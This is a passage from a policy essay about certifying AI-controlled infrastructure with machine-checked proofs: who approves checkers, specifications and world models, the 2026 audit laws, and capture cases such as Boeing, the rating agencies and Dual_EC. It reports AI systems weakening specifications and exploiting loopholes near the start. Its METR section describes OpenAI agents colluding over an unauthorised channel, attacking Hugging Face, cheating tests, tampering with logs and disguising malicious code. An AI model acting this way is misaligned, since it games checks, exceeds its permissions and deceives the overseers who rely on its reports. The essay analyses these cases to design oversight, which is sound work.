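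An AI may also have a reason to leave an error in place. If the same system writes a specification and then has to prove that a controller meets it, the easiest way to succeed is to weaken the specification. *SWE-Proof* discusses this incentive. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead. Baudart and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent "solved" a competition problem by exploiting a loophole in its formal statement, and produced a proper solution only in a later session.

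These cases can arise even if the AI has no long-term plan. An AI that wanted freedom to act later would gain a lot from a gap in the specification, because no proof checker would detect the gap and a copy of the AI might not report it. The regulator should therefore use AI systems from different developers to write the specification, build the controller and review the result, and people should decide disputed cases.

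### Ways to check the statement

A prover can compare two AI systems' formalisations of a rule just as it can compare two human teams'. The comparison would expose the faulty reserve formula if the other system had written it correctly. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used AI to produce a readable version and an executable version of each of 3,037 programming specifications. Attempts to prove the two versions equivalent exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed every test and AI judge.

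Expert reviewers still found misunderstandings shared by both versions in 9 of 300 problems. Wang and colleagues derived one version from the other, so two independent authors might share fewer. The prover may also fail to reach an answer. Zhang and colleagues' prover established equivalence for only 113 of 183 pairs, though a stronger one would probably settle more. World models need a different approach, because two good models of electricity demand will not be identical. The regulator could ask for a proof of safety in each model, which might double the developer's work.

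Back-translation is cheaper and lets lawyers take part. An AI that has not seen the original rule translates the formula back into English, and a person compares the two. This should reveal a missing exception. But an AI that reads a definition called `enoughReserve` may just report that the grid has enough reserve, so the regulator should first replace such names with meaningless labels. The AI's translation can also be wrong. Baudart and colleagues report that researchers who reviewed 600 AI-written descriptions of items in a Rocq library rated 82% acceptable, 15% in need of improvement and 3% incorrect.

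A regulator can test the people and AI systems doing the work by deliberately altering what they are given. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) changes one number in a problem and checks whether the formal version changes too. If a grid rule's limit goes from 60 seconds to 90 and the formula still contains 60, the AI may be reproducing something from its training. The regulator can also plant errors in a finished specification. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors and also find 9 real ones, they have probably missed about one real error. Planted errors are easy to make, but they take up reviewers' time, and the estimate of missed errors is too low if real errors are harder to see than planted ones.

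Challenge cases with known answers are as useful for AI-written specifications as for human-written ones. Running the faulty reserve formula on a grid with 700 megawatts of reserve and a 900-megawatt station would expose the error at once. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running specifications caught errors that AI judges missed. The main drawback is the time experts need to supply the right answers. The cases also cover only situations that somebody thought of.

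The AI agents in *Vero* can search for some faults in specifications without an answer key. They try to prove that a reference program violates a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that it contradicts another specification. They found two contradictory specifications for the same piece of text-encoding software. This approach cannot detect a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behavior.

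Expert reading is the most direct check, and it works best on short statements. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians who use AI to write Lean to still learn to read Lean statements. Browning and colleagues kept their statements short by using definitions from Mathlib that its community had already reviewed. A regulator could build a similar library of terms such as "reserve" and "disconnection", so that each new specification added only a few lines. Building the library would take experts a long time. AI auditors also found 11 faulty statements after Browning and colleagues' own review, which suggests that expert reading should not be the only check.

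A realistic world model cannot be short, but regulators can compare its predictions with measurements, regardless of who wrote it. The new difficulty with an AI-written model is that the AI may have been trained on published records of past blackouts, so the regulator would need new or unpublished measurements to validate the model.

### Tools that build their successors

In the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a program can be dangerous even if its source code is clean. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and developers often compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. Whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password. Whenever it compiled a compiler, it added both alterations to the new one. An attacker could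 then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and every later version would still contain them.

AI systems now write parts of the software that proof checkers depend on. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude write a 7,800-line proof that one stage of a compiler for Rocq preserves the meaning of programs. The work took about 96 hours, whereas experts had needed several months for a closely related proof. For *CompCert4Lean* (2026), AI agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. De Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler, which translates con-leche, the AI-written checker, into machine code.

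Proofs give some protection, because an older checker can examine what a newer AI has written, as Lean's official kernel did with the correctness proof for con-leche. Engineers can also test the older compilers with David Wheeler's "diverse double-compiling". They compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the final output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler's machine code contains nothing that its source code doesn't, unless the unrelated compiler carries the same attack.

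Specifications have no equivalent test, and AI models already learn from specifications that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues used Kimi-K3 to write specifications and DeepSeek models to plan and judge them, then trained two new specification-writing models on the results. Experts reviewed only 300 of the 3,037 programming problems and found errors in 21. The team kept those 300 out of the training data. If the other problems had errors at the same rate, about 190 more would be wrong, and the new models could learn the same misreadings even though no one planted them.

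To limit this, a regulator could record which models and tools produced each component and require at least one check that is independent of them. For a checker, an older kernel written by people, with its known bugs fixed, would be enough. For a specification, people who know the grid should do the check, working from the statute itself without seeing an earlier AI's translation.

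## Which bodies could do the accrediting

The people who check a specification or a kernel need to work for a body with legal authority to refuse a component. In most product safety law, that authority starts with the legislature that passes the law. An accreditor then decides which organisations are competent to certify products under it, and those certification bodies examine the products that developers submit.

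Nobody on this chain approves components. Accreditors approve organisations, certification bodies approve products, and each certification body mostly chooses its own tools. If that continued under a proof requirement, a developer with a faulty proof could look for a certification body whose checker would accept it. One way to add the missing jobs would be:

| Link in the chain | Usual job | Added job under a proof requirement |
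|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Passes the safety law | Sets the acceptable failure rate and settles the other political parts of the specification |
| Accreditor | Decides which bodies may certify | Approves proof checkers, by version and configuration, for all certification bodies |
| Certification body | Examines products | Runs the approved checker, and confirms that the world model suits the site and that the controller on the grid is the one in the proof |
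| Developer | Submits the product | Supplies the proof and measurements of its own equipment |

A government agency would still have to write the rest of the specification. The industry's regulator should be responsible for the shared parts of the world model, such as how often storms disable several power stations at once. An accreditor that also deals with medical laboratories and lift inspectors lacks an electricity regulator's knowledge of storms and power stations.

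With the work divided this way, certification is easy because running a checker takes little judgement. Most of the judgement goes into approving the checker, the specification and the model. The AI audit laws of 2026, however, deal mainly with the people who would certify.

### Four designs

A government agency could approve the components itself. The Swiss Federal Chancellery moved in this direction when it took over most examinations of voting systems from private certifiers. Cryptography is a closer precedent, because the state approves the shared component once and private bodies do the repetitive work. NIST decides which encryption algorithms US federal agencies may use, accredited private laboratories test the products that contain them, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. But companies have often waited more than a year for that final review, which would be far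 too long for a checker with a known soundness bug.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about a proposed federal check on new AI models, which would bind only as far as the responsible federal centre had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. The institute also points out that, with only about five leading AI companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. That argument is even stronger for proof checkers, because a regulator could manage with three or four checkers.

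Most countries instead rely on private bodies under a national accreditor, an arrangement described in the ISO/IEC 17000 family of standards. ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditors, 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and 17025 covers testing laboratories. To accredit a laboratory, assessors read its procedures, interview its staff and watch them carry out tests. The accreditation lists the kinds of test it covers, and the assessors return regularly. Each EU country has one national accreditor, which may not make a profit or compete with the bodies it accredits. To assess products under EU law, a certification body also needs its government to notify the European Commission about it, after which it is called a "notified body".

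An accreditation could name a proof checker among a laboratory's methods, but the assessors would mainly examine whether the laboratory used it competently, not whether it was sound. ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated within its intended range. By that reasoning, Lean's official kernel would probably have passed in early July 2026, when it contained several undiscovered bugs.

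Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a third design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

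This depends on the government being able to see the outcomes. A grid controller certified for one failure in a million hours could run for decades without anyone learning whether its regulator had approved a good world model. Competition suits proof checkers better, because the government could test each licensed regulator by sending it proofs that exploit recently discovered bugs and seeing which ones it accepts. Competition would work worst for specifications, since the developer could then choose its own definition of safety.

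The fourth design is an open technical community with no legal mandate, the kind that maintains proof checkers now. A non-profit organisation develops Lean's official kernel, and volunteers, academics and companies write other kernels. Anyone can read the code, try to break it and publish the result. The community responds quickly, as it did to the false Collatz proof. But its members have no legal duty to fix a fault by a deadline, warn a regulator before disclosing the fault or keep supporting a version that a power company relies on. Their funders could also lose interest.

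For checkers, it seems best for an AI regulator to decide which versions count in law while the open community finds and repairs faults. ANSSI already does something similar in France, where it sets conditions for using Coq as evidence but leaves Coq's development to others.

### What the 2026 laws accredit

California came closest to trying Hadfield and Clark's design. Under an early version of its bill, according to a summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from any that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This partial protection from lawsuits would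 have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification.

By July 2026 the bill no longer offered that protection. It would instead have created a seven-person commission to write standards for AI auditors, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. One set would have covered compliance with state law, and a more demanding set would have covered systems that went well beyond it. The legislature dropped the commission before passing the bill on 30 August, and the governor signed it on 9 September.

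The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much more modest. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If they do and someone later sues them, the audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

Applicants must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. An organisation that planned to check proofs with Lean would presumably list Lean, so this requirement is the closest the act comes to accrediting a component. But the agency designates the organisation and has no separate duty to approve its tools. The organisation need only report changes to this information once a year. Lean's developers released soundness fixes on four dates in under two months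 in 2026, so an annual update would soon be out of date.

A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law. Auditors must pay a fee, disclose information about themselves and follow rules on independence, with partial exemptions for licensed accountants. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules. The legislature's summary of the law doesn't mention any test of whether an auditor could judge a technical argument.

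Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first US state to require audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that train the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework.

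Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor with "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of such models. The audit section does not require any agency to confirm this competence before the work begins. The developer chooses the auditor, and the state learns about the auditor's methods from the finished report. California will designate verifiers, but developers will not have to hire them.

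Virginia does not yet require audits or license auditors, although *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, counts it as the third state. An act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) required a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs was feasible and, if it recommended one, whether the state could license them. The report was due on 1 November. The commission also had to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, which the state should establish before it licenses anyone to measure that risk.

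The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies, but mainly for biometric systems. It classes AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply as high-risk, but lets the developer assess its own compliance. So the Act would not require an outside body to certify the grid controller, even after the duties for such systems begin in December 2027. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the Commission's AI Office. The panel can help develop methods for evaluating general-purpose AI models and warn of serious risks from them. Its members might be well placed to judge a proof checker, but the panel has no power to approve one.

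### Federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the main plan in the US Congress for accrediting private verifiers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version directs an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department to license and oversee IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists what the Under Secretary would have to regulate, including conflicts of interest, licence applications and the minimum requirements for an assessment.

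*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR comes closest to a licensing system, since a developer would need approval before releasing each advanced model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by early December.

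| Law or bill | Position in December 2026 | What an authority would approve or register |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Verification organisations that apply |
| AB 1405, California | Law, with a registry due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors |
| AI Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Nothing; the developer chooses its auditor |
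| HB 797, Virginia | Law ordering a study | Nothing yet |
| AI Act, EU | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Notified bodies |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | Verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Each advanced AI model, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | AI models, through government evaluation |

The "models" in the last two rows are AI systems, not world models. The other rows list only organisations and people, or nothing. A proof checker, a specification or a world model would be involved only indirectly, as part of the method a verifier or evaluator used.

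Congress might not need a separate law to change this. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Under Secretary could probably use the minimum requirements for an assessment to let a verifier rely on a proof only if an approved checker has accepted it. That would create a list of approved checkers through an ordinary regulation. Approving world models this way would be harder, because the regulator would need expertise in every industry where developers wanted to use a proof.

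Developers may have to choose auditors before any of these systems exists. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told the leading AI companies to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. California's criteria for judging such auditors are not due until a year later.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of private verification argue that legislation cannot keep up with the technology. The Alliance for Secure AI told the California committee that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, and that a standing body could update them. The non-profit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. Competing organisations would improve their ways of testing against a single public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose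 work failed in practice.

The experience with Lean supports the point about speed, since replacing a faulty kernel should not require amending a statute. But Fathom's "one public standard" leaves most of the specification unwritten. If each verifier decided what "adequate" meant, one might allow the grid controller to disconnect a hospital while another might forbid it. Competing verifiers could reasonably use different checkers, as long as they all used the same formula.

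The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless the legislature amended it, arguing that no seven-person commission could understand auditing methods and risks across health care, finance, infrastructure and every other industry. It pointed out that established standards organisations draw on thousands of specialists. It also complained that the bill did not make clear whether the commission had to follow the normal procedure for regulations, including public comment and court review. These are good objections to letting one small commission approve world models. They are weaker for a proof checker, because it does the same job whether the proof concerns a bank or a power station, so seven well-chosen people might be enough to assess it.

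TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill outright. It warned that California, Ohio and Connecticut were developing different frameworks and that companies could face technically incompatible requirements. This is a serious problem for formal specifications, because two states' formulas could contradict each other, and then no system could be proved to satisfy both. For checkers, states could avoid the problem by accepting one another's approvals. In Virginia, Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that compulsory verification would add complexity without clear evidence that it protected anyone. Such evidence is scarce, but it will remain so until a government tries a scheme and measures the results.

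Some AI companies have supported outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California committee's analysis. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the FAA, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties. Anthropic's accompanying proposal suggested exploring licences for evaluators. Such licences would accredit people and organisations but leave open who approves their tools.

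### Who could judge a kernel or a model?

In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, professional rules and the resources for such complex work. Opponents of the bill had reason to stress this, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, a more neutral observer, sees a similar difficulty. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls assessing AI systems effectively an open technical and policy challenge, partly because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure.

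Judging a proof checker is a narrower skill. No official register of kernel experts exists, but the 36 entries in the Lean Kernel Arena suggest that perhaps a few dozen people have written a checker for Lean. Adding the specialists in Rocq, Isabelle and the HOL family might bring the total to a few hundred worldwide, though this is a guess. Many more people could find a bug with the help of a good AI model.

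Their employers include universities, public research institutes such as Inria, the non-profit behind Lean, and security firms such as Trail of Bits. Some, such as Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, work for AI companies. A regulator would have to compete with those companies for staff and might also need access to their strongest models. It could reduce its dependence on any one company by using models from several.

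Approving checkers would probably take a manageable number of people. Qualifying one version of Alt-Ergo took up to three person-months. If a kernel took as long, and the regulator approved four kernels with four major updates each per year, the work would take 48 person-months, or four full-time jobs. Having experts attack each version would add to this, but a team of a dozen might be enough. California's AB 1405 provides only for a registry, yet the state's agency estimated that an earlier version would cost it between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). At $250,000 per person, that would pay for 20 to 40 specialists.

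Accrediting world models would take far more people, because the work grows with every new industry, whereas one kernel can serve them all. To use invented figures, if the law covered 30 kinds of infrastructure and each model occupied ten people for a year, the first round would take 300 person-years. Maintaining the models would add to this, since the grid changes even when the software does not.

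Few people know both electricity networks and Lean, but the regulator doesn't need many who do. Grid engineers can compare the model's predictions with measurements without reading its formal text. Formal methods specialists can then check that the formal model used in the proof produces those predictions. The two groups should examine the assumptions together, because an engineer may not notice that a definition leaves out voltage, and a formal methods specialist may not know that voltage matters.

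Independent grid engineers may be harder to find than kernel experts. Some grid engineers work at universities or for regulators, but many with recent practical experience work for the grid operators and equipment makers that would submit the models or benefit from their approval.

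## How certification bodies come to serve those they certify

A certification body can have competent staff and full legal authority and still come to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Political scientists call this capture. It doesn't require bribery, and it can come about in several ways:

- The certifier earns its income from the companies it judges.
- Companies can choose among rival certifiers, so a strict one loses business.
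- The certifier needs the company's experts, data or equipment to do its work.
- Staff move between the certifier and the industry, or hope to.
- Politicians press for quicker or more lenient approvals.
- Another arm of the state secretly shapes a standard for its own purposes.

Letting companies choose their certifier can do harm even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe product, their mistakes are independent, and a company needs only one approval. The chance that at least one of n certifiers passes the product is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three certifiers and 65% for ten.

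### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor misreported the angle at which the wings met the air.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing paid its employees who did this work, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules. The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep novel or safety-critical designs for itself. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the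 aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The committee's investigators found several things that Boeing's FAA representatives knew or agreed to but apparently did not pass on:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the representatives knew about the test.
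- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues at Boeing dismissed them.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) describes a separate official review, which also faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the change.

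Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

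FAA managers also sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In 2012, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process, and the agency responded partly by expanding delegation. Staff also moved between the FAA and industry. Ali Bahrami managed the FAA's airliner certification directorate until 2013, then worked for the main aerospace lobby group, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of safety. Such a career is not evidence that anyone favored industry in a decision, so this kind of capture is hard to prove.

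The House committee called the result "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members dismissed it as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the main findings do not depend on one party. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that during testing to return the MAX to service after the crashes, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure.

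*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing's delegated staff were not adequately independent and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its summary does not use the word "capture" but describes much the same weakness. The report also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

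That last finding makes the case especially relevant to safety proofs. In a proof about MCAS, the pilot's reaction time would have been an assumption in the world model. A proof that assumed four seconds could have been valid and passed every proof checker while the evidence against that assumption stayed in Boeing's files.

### Ratings paid for by the seller

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. Most investors could not examine the loans, so they relied on agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), whose top rating, AAA, signalled almost no risk of loss. The agencies once charged investors for ratings, but since 1970 they have charged the issuer, the party selling the security, as the US Senate's investigations subcommittee explains in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

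An issuer that disliked one credit rating agency's rating could take its next deal to another. The three largest agencies increased their combined annual revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex securities. In a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said the two biggest had let Wall Street affect their independence "for the money".

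The banks also had access to the agencies' rating models. A bank could run a draft pool of loans through the model and swap loans until the pool just qualified for the rating the bank wanted. Suppose the model treated two borrowers with the same credit score as equally risky, although one had never proved their income and paid a higher interest rate. The bank could fill the pool with loans to borrowers who hadn't proved their income, which would raise the interest the pool earned without changing its predicted losses. A model that was right on average for ordinary loans could therefore be badly wrong about the loans that banks selected using it.

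Some analysts knew that the models were inadequate. In 2008, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission quoted one who complained that her rating agency's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk, but added that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The commission's final report found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that the two biggest agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk, the grade for risky investments. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities, as well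 as 1,900 securities built largely out of other securities.

Moody's defended its ratings as honest judgements. Weill told the commission in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010) that in early 2007 Moody's still believed the securities it had rated had enough protection against losses. This defence is partly credible, because most forecasters underestimated the fall in house prices. But Senate investigators found that both agencies had known of rising defaults on risky mortgages in 2006 and kept issuing favourable ratings for six months, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Honest error and capture can occur together, because an agency paid by issuers loses business if it corrects a lenient model before its rivals do, and so has a reason to wait for more evidence.

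### A suspected back door in a NIST standard

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. Computers usually make them with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a secret starting number into a long series of numbers that look random. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

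Dual_EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Adding P to itself s times gives a point written sP. This is easy to calculate from s, but working backwards from sP to s is practically impossible. If s is the generator's current secret number, each step produces:

output = the first coordinate of sQ, without its leading 16 bits

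next secret number = the first coordinate of sP

Now suppose that whoever chose the points secretly picked a number d and set P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

Someone who knows d and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover candidates for sQ, and multiply each by d. One of the results is sP, which gives the next secret number. They can identify the right candidate by checking it against a little more output. From then on they can predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys. Nobody else can feasibly find d from P and Q.

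The NSA supplied P and Q. According to an outside review, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST learned of the possible back door in 2005, while helping a financial industry committee draft an earlier version of the standard. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was not quite random. Discarding more bits would have fixed this and, as people realised later, made the back door impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

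NIST added a method for generating new points, but makers who wanted NIST's validation had to include the original ones. NIST staff told the reviewers that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and that they had thought a back door unlikely. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time. One employee admitted that NIST had asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when it should have asked whether a standard should contain any algorithm that might have one.

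After the security expert Bruce Schneier publicised the problem in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. It changed its position only in September 2013, after leaked documents described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. About 70 government vendors were still using Dual_EC that month, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). Within days of the leak, NIST advised against using the algorithm, but it did not publish a final standard that omitted it until June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

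Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept d. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, and believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Felten also pointed out that this kind of weakness helps other attackers, because a vendor or malicious insider can substitute their own Q. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q.

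Omohundro suggests NIST as one of the bodies that should write provable contracts. A spy agency might want a safety specification to have a gap that only it knew about, so that it could take control of a foreign power's AI systems. The Dual_EC case suggests that a respected partner could introduce such a gap in a definition that looked like a technical detail, and that an honest standards body could still miss it. Outside cryptographers found the weakness in Dual_EC, but only because NIST had published the algorithm.

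### Who paid for METR's investigation

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Certifiers of AI systems would depend similarly on the company they examine, although neither group was certifying anything in this case.

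Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They analysed the agents' records with AI models, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI also decided which week of activity the inquiry would cover. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

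METR says it is funded by donations. It acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and credits, and says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. Some readers found this inadequate, including a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, who argued that the report could not count as independent because METR's future access and free credits depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter still thought the investigators had done a great job under the restrictions.

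The findings do not look softened. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system, including by attempting to tamper with logs. OpenAI's influence is more visible in what the investigators could examine. They could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had barred even its own researchers from accessing. They relied for most of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack.

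In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the OpenAI model analysing the record did not make the deception clear. The investigators caught and reported this, and saw no evidence that the model had played down the deception on purpose, but three people could not reread everything in six days. A certifier that used the developer's own AI to review a specification or world model would have the same problem, and the developer would have more to gain from a favourable result.

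### Where the pressure would go under a proof requirement

Corrupting the verdict itself would be a poor strategy under a proof requirement if the regulator published the proof and everything it refers to, because anyone could then run an approved checker and expose a false certificate in an afternoon. Developers would often resist publication, though. The company behind the grid controller would call its software a trade secret, and the grid operator would worry about showing attackers a detailed model of the network. If the files stayed secret, only the few bodies with access could repeat the check.

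With the verdict so easy to test, a company seeking leniency would concentrate on decisions that the checker takes as given.

| Decision | What a captured body might do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the proof is valid | Certify a proof that the checker rejects | Anyone rerunning a published proof |
| Which axioms a proof may use | Allow one that trusts compiled code, to save time | The list of axioms, if a reader understands the danger |
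| What counts as safe | Leave brief local blackouts out of the definition of failure | Public scrutiny of the specification, or complaints after a blackout |
| What the world model covers | Treat power station failures as independent | Years of records, or an accident |
| Whether the controller on the grid is the one in the proof | Skip the inspection | An unannounced inspection by someone else |

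The world model is probably the most attractive target, because a small change to it can be worth a lot of money and is hard to prove wrong. In the earlier example of the grid's two largest stations, treating their failures as independent keeps the calculated rate of double failures just within the certificate's limit. A controller that could not survive a double failure would still pass if nothing else went wrong. If the model included even a small shared cause of failure, the same controller would exceed the limit tenfold.

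The developer could therefore avoid paying for hundreds of megawatts of extra batteries by persuading the regulator to accept one assumption. Its engineers might sincerely believe that assumption, and ten years of records could easily contain nothing that contradicts it. The regulator could give in without lying or breaking a rule, and every proof checker would confirm the resulting certificate.

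The rating agencies' experience suggests that developers could also end up choosing designs that take advantage of errors in the world model. A developer needs the model to construct a proof, so the regulator cannot keep it secret. An AI could then test thousands of controller designs against the model and choose the cheapest one that passed. If the model underestimated some risk, designs that saved money by accepting that risk would tend to be chosen, just as the riskiest loans could end up in AAA pools.

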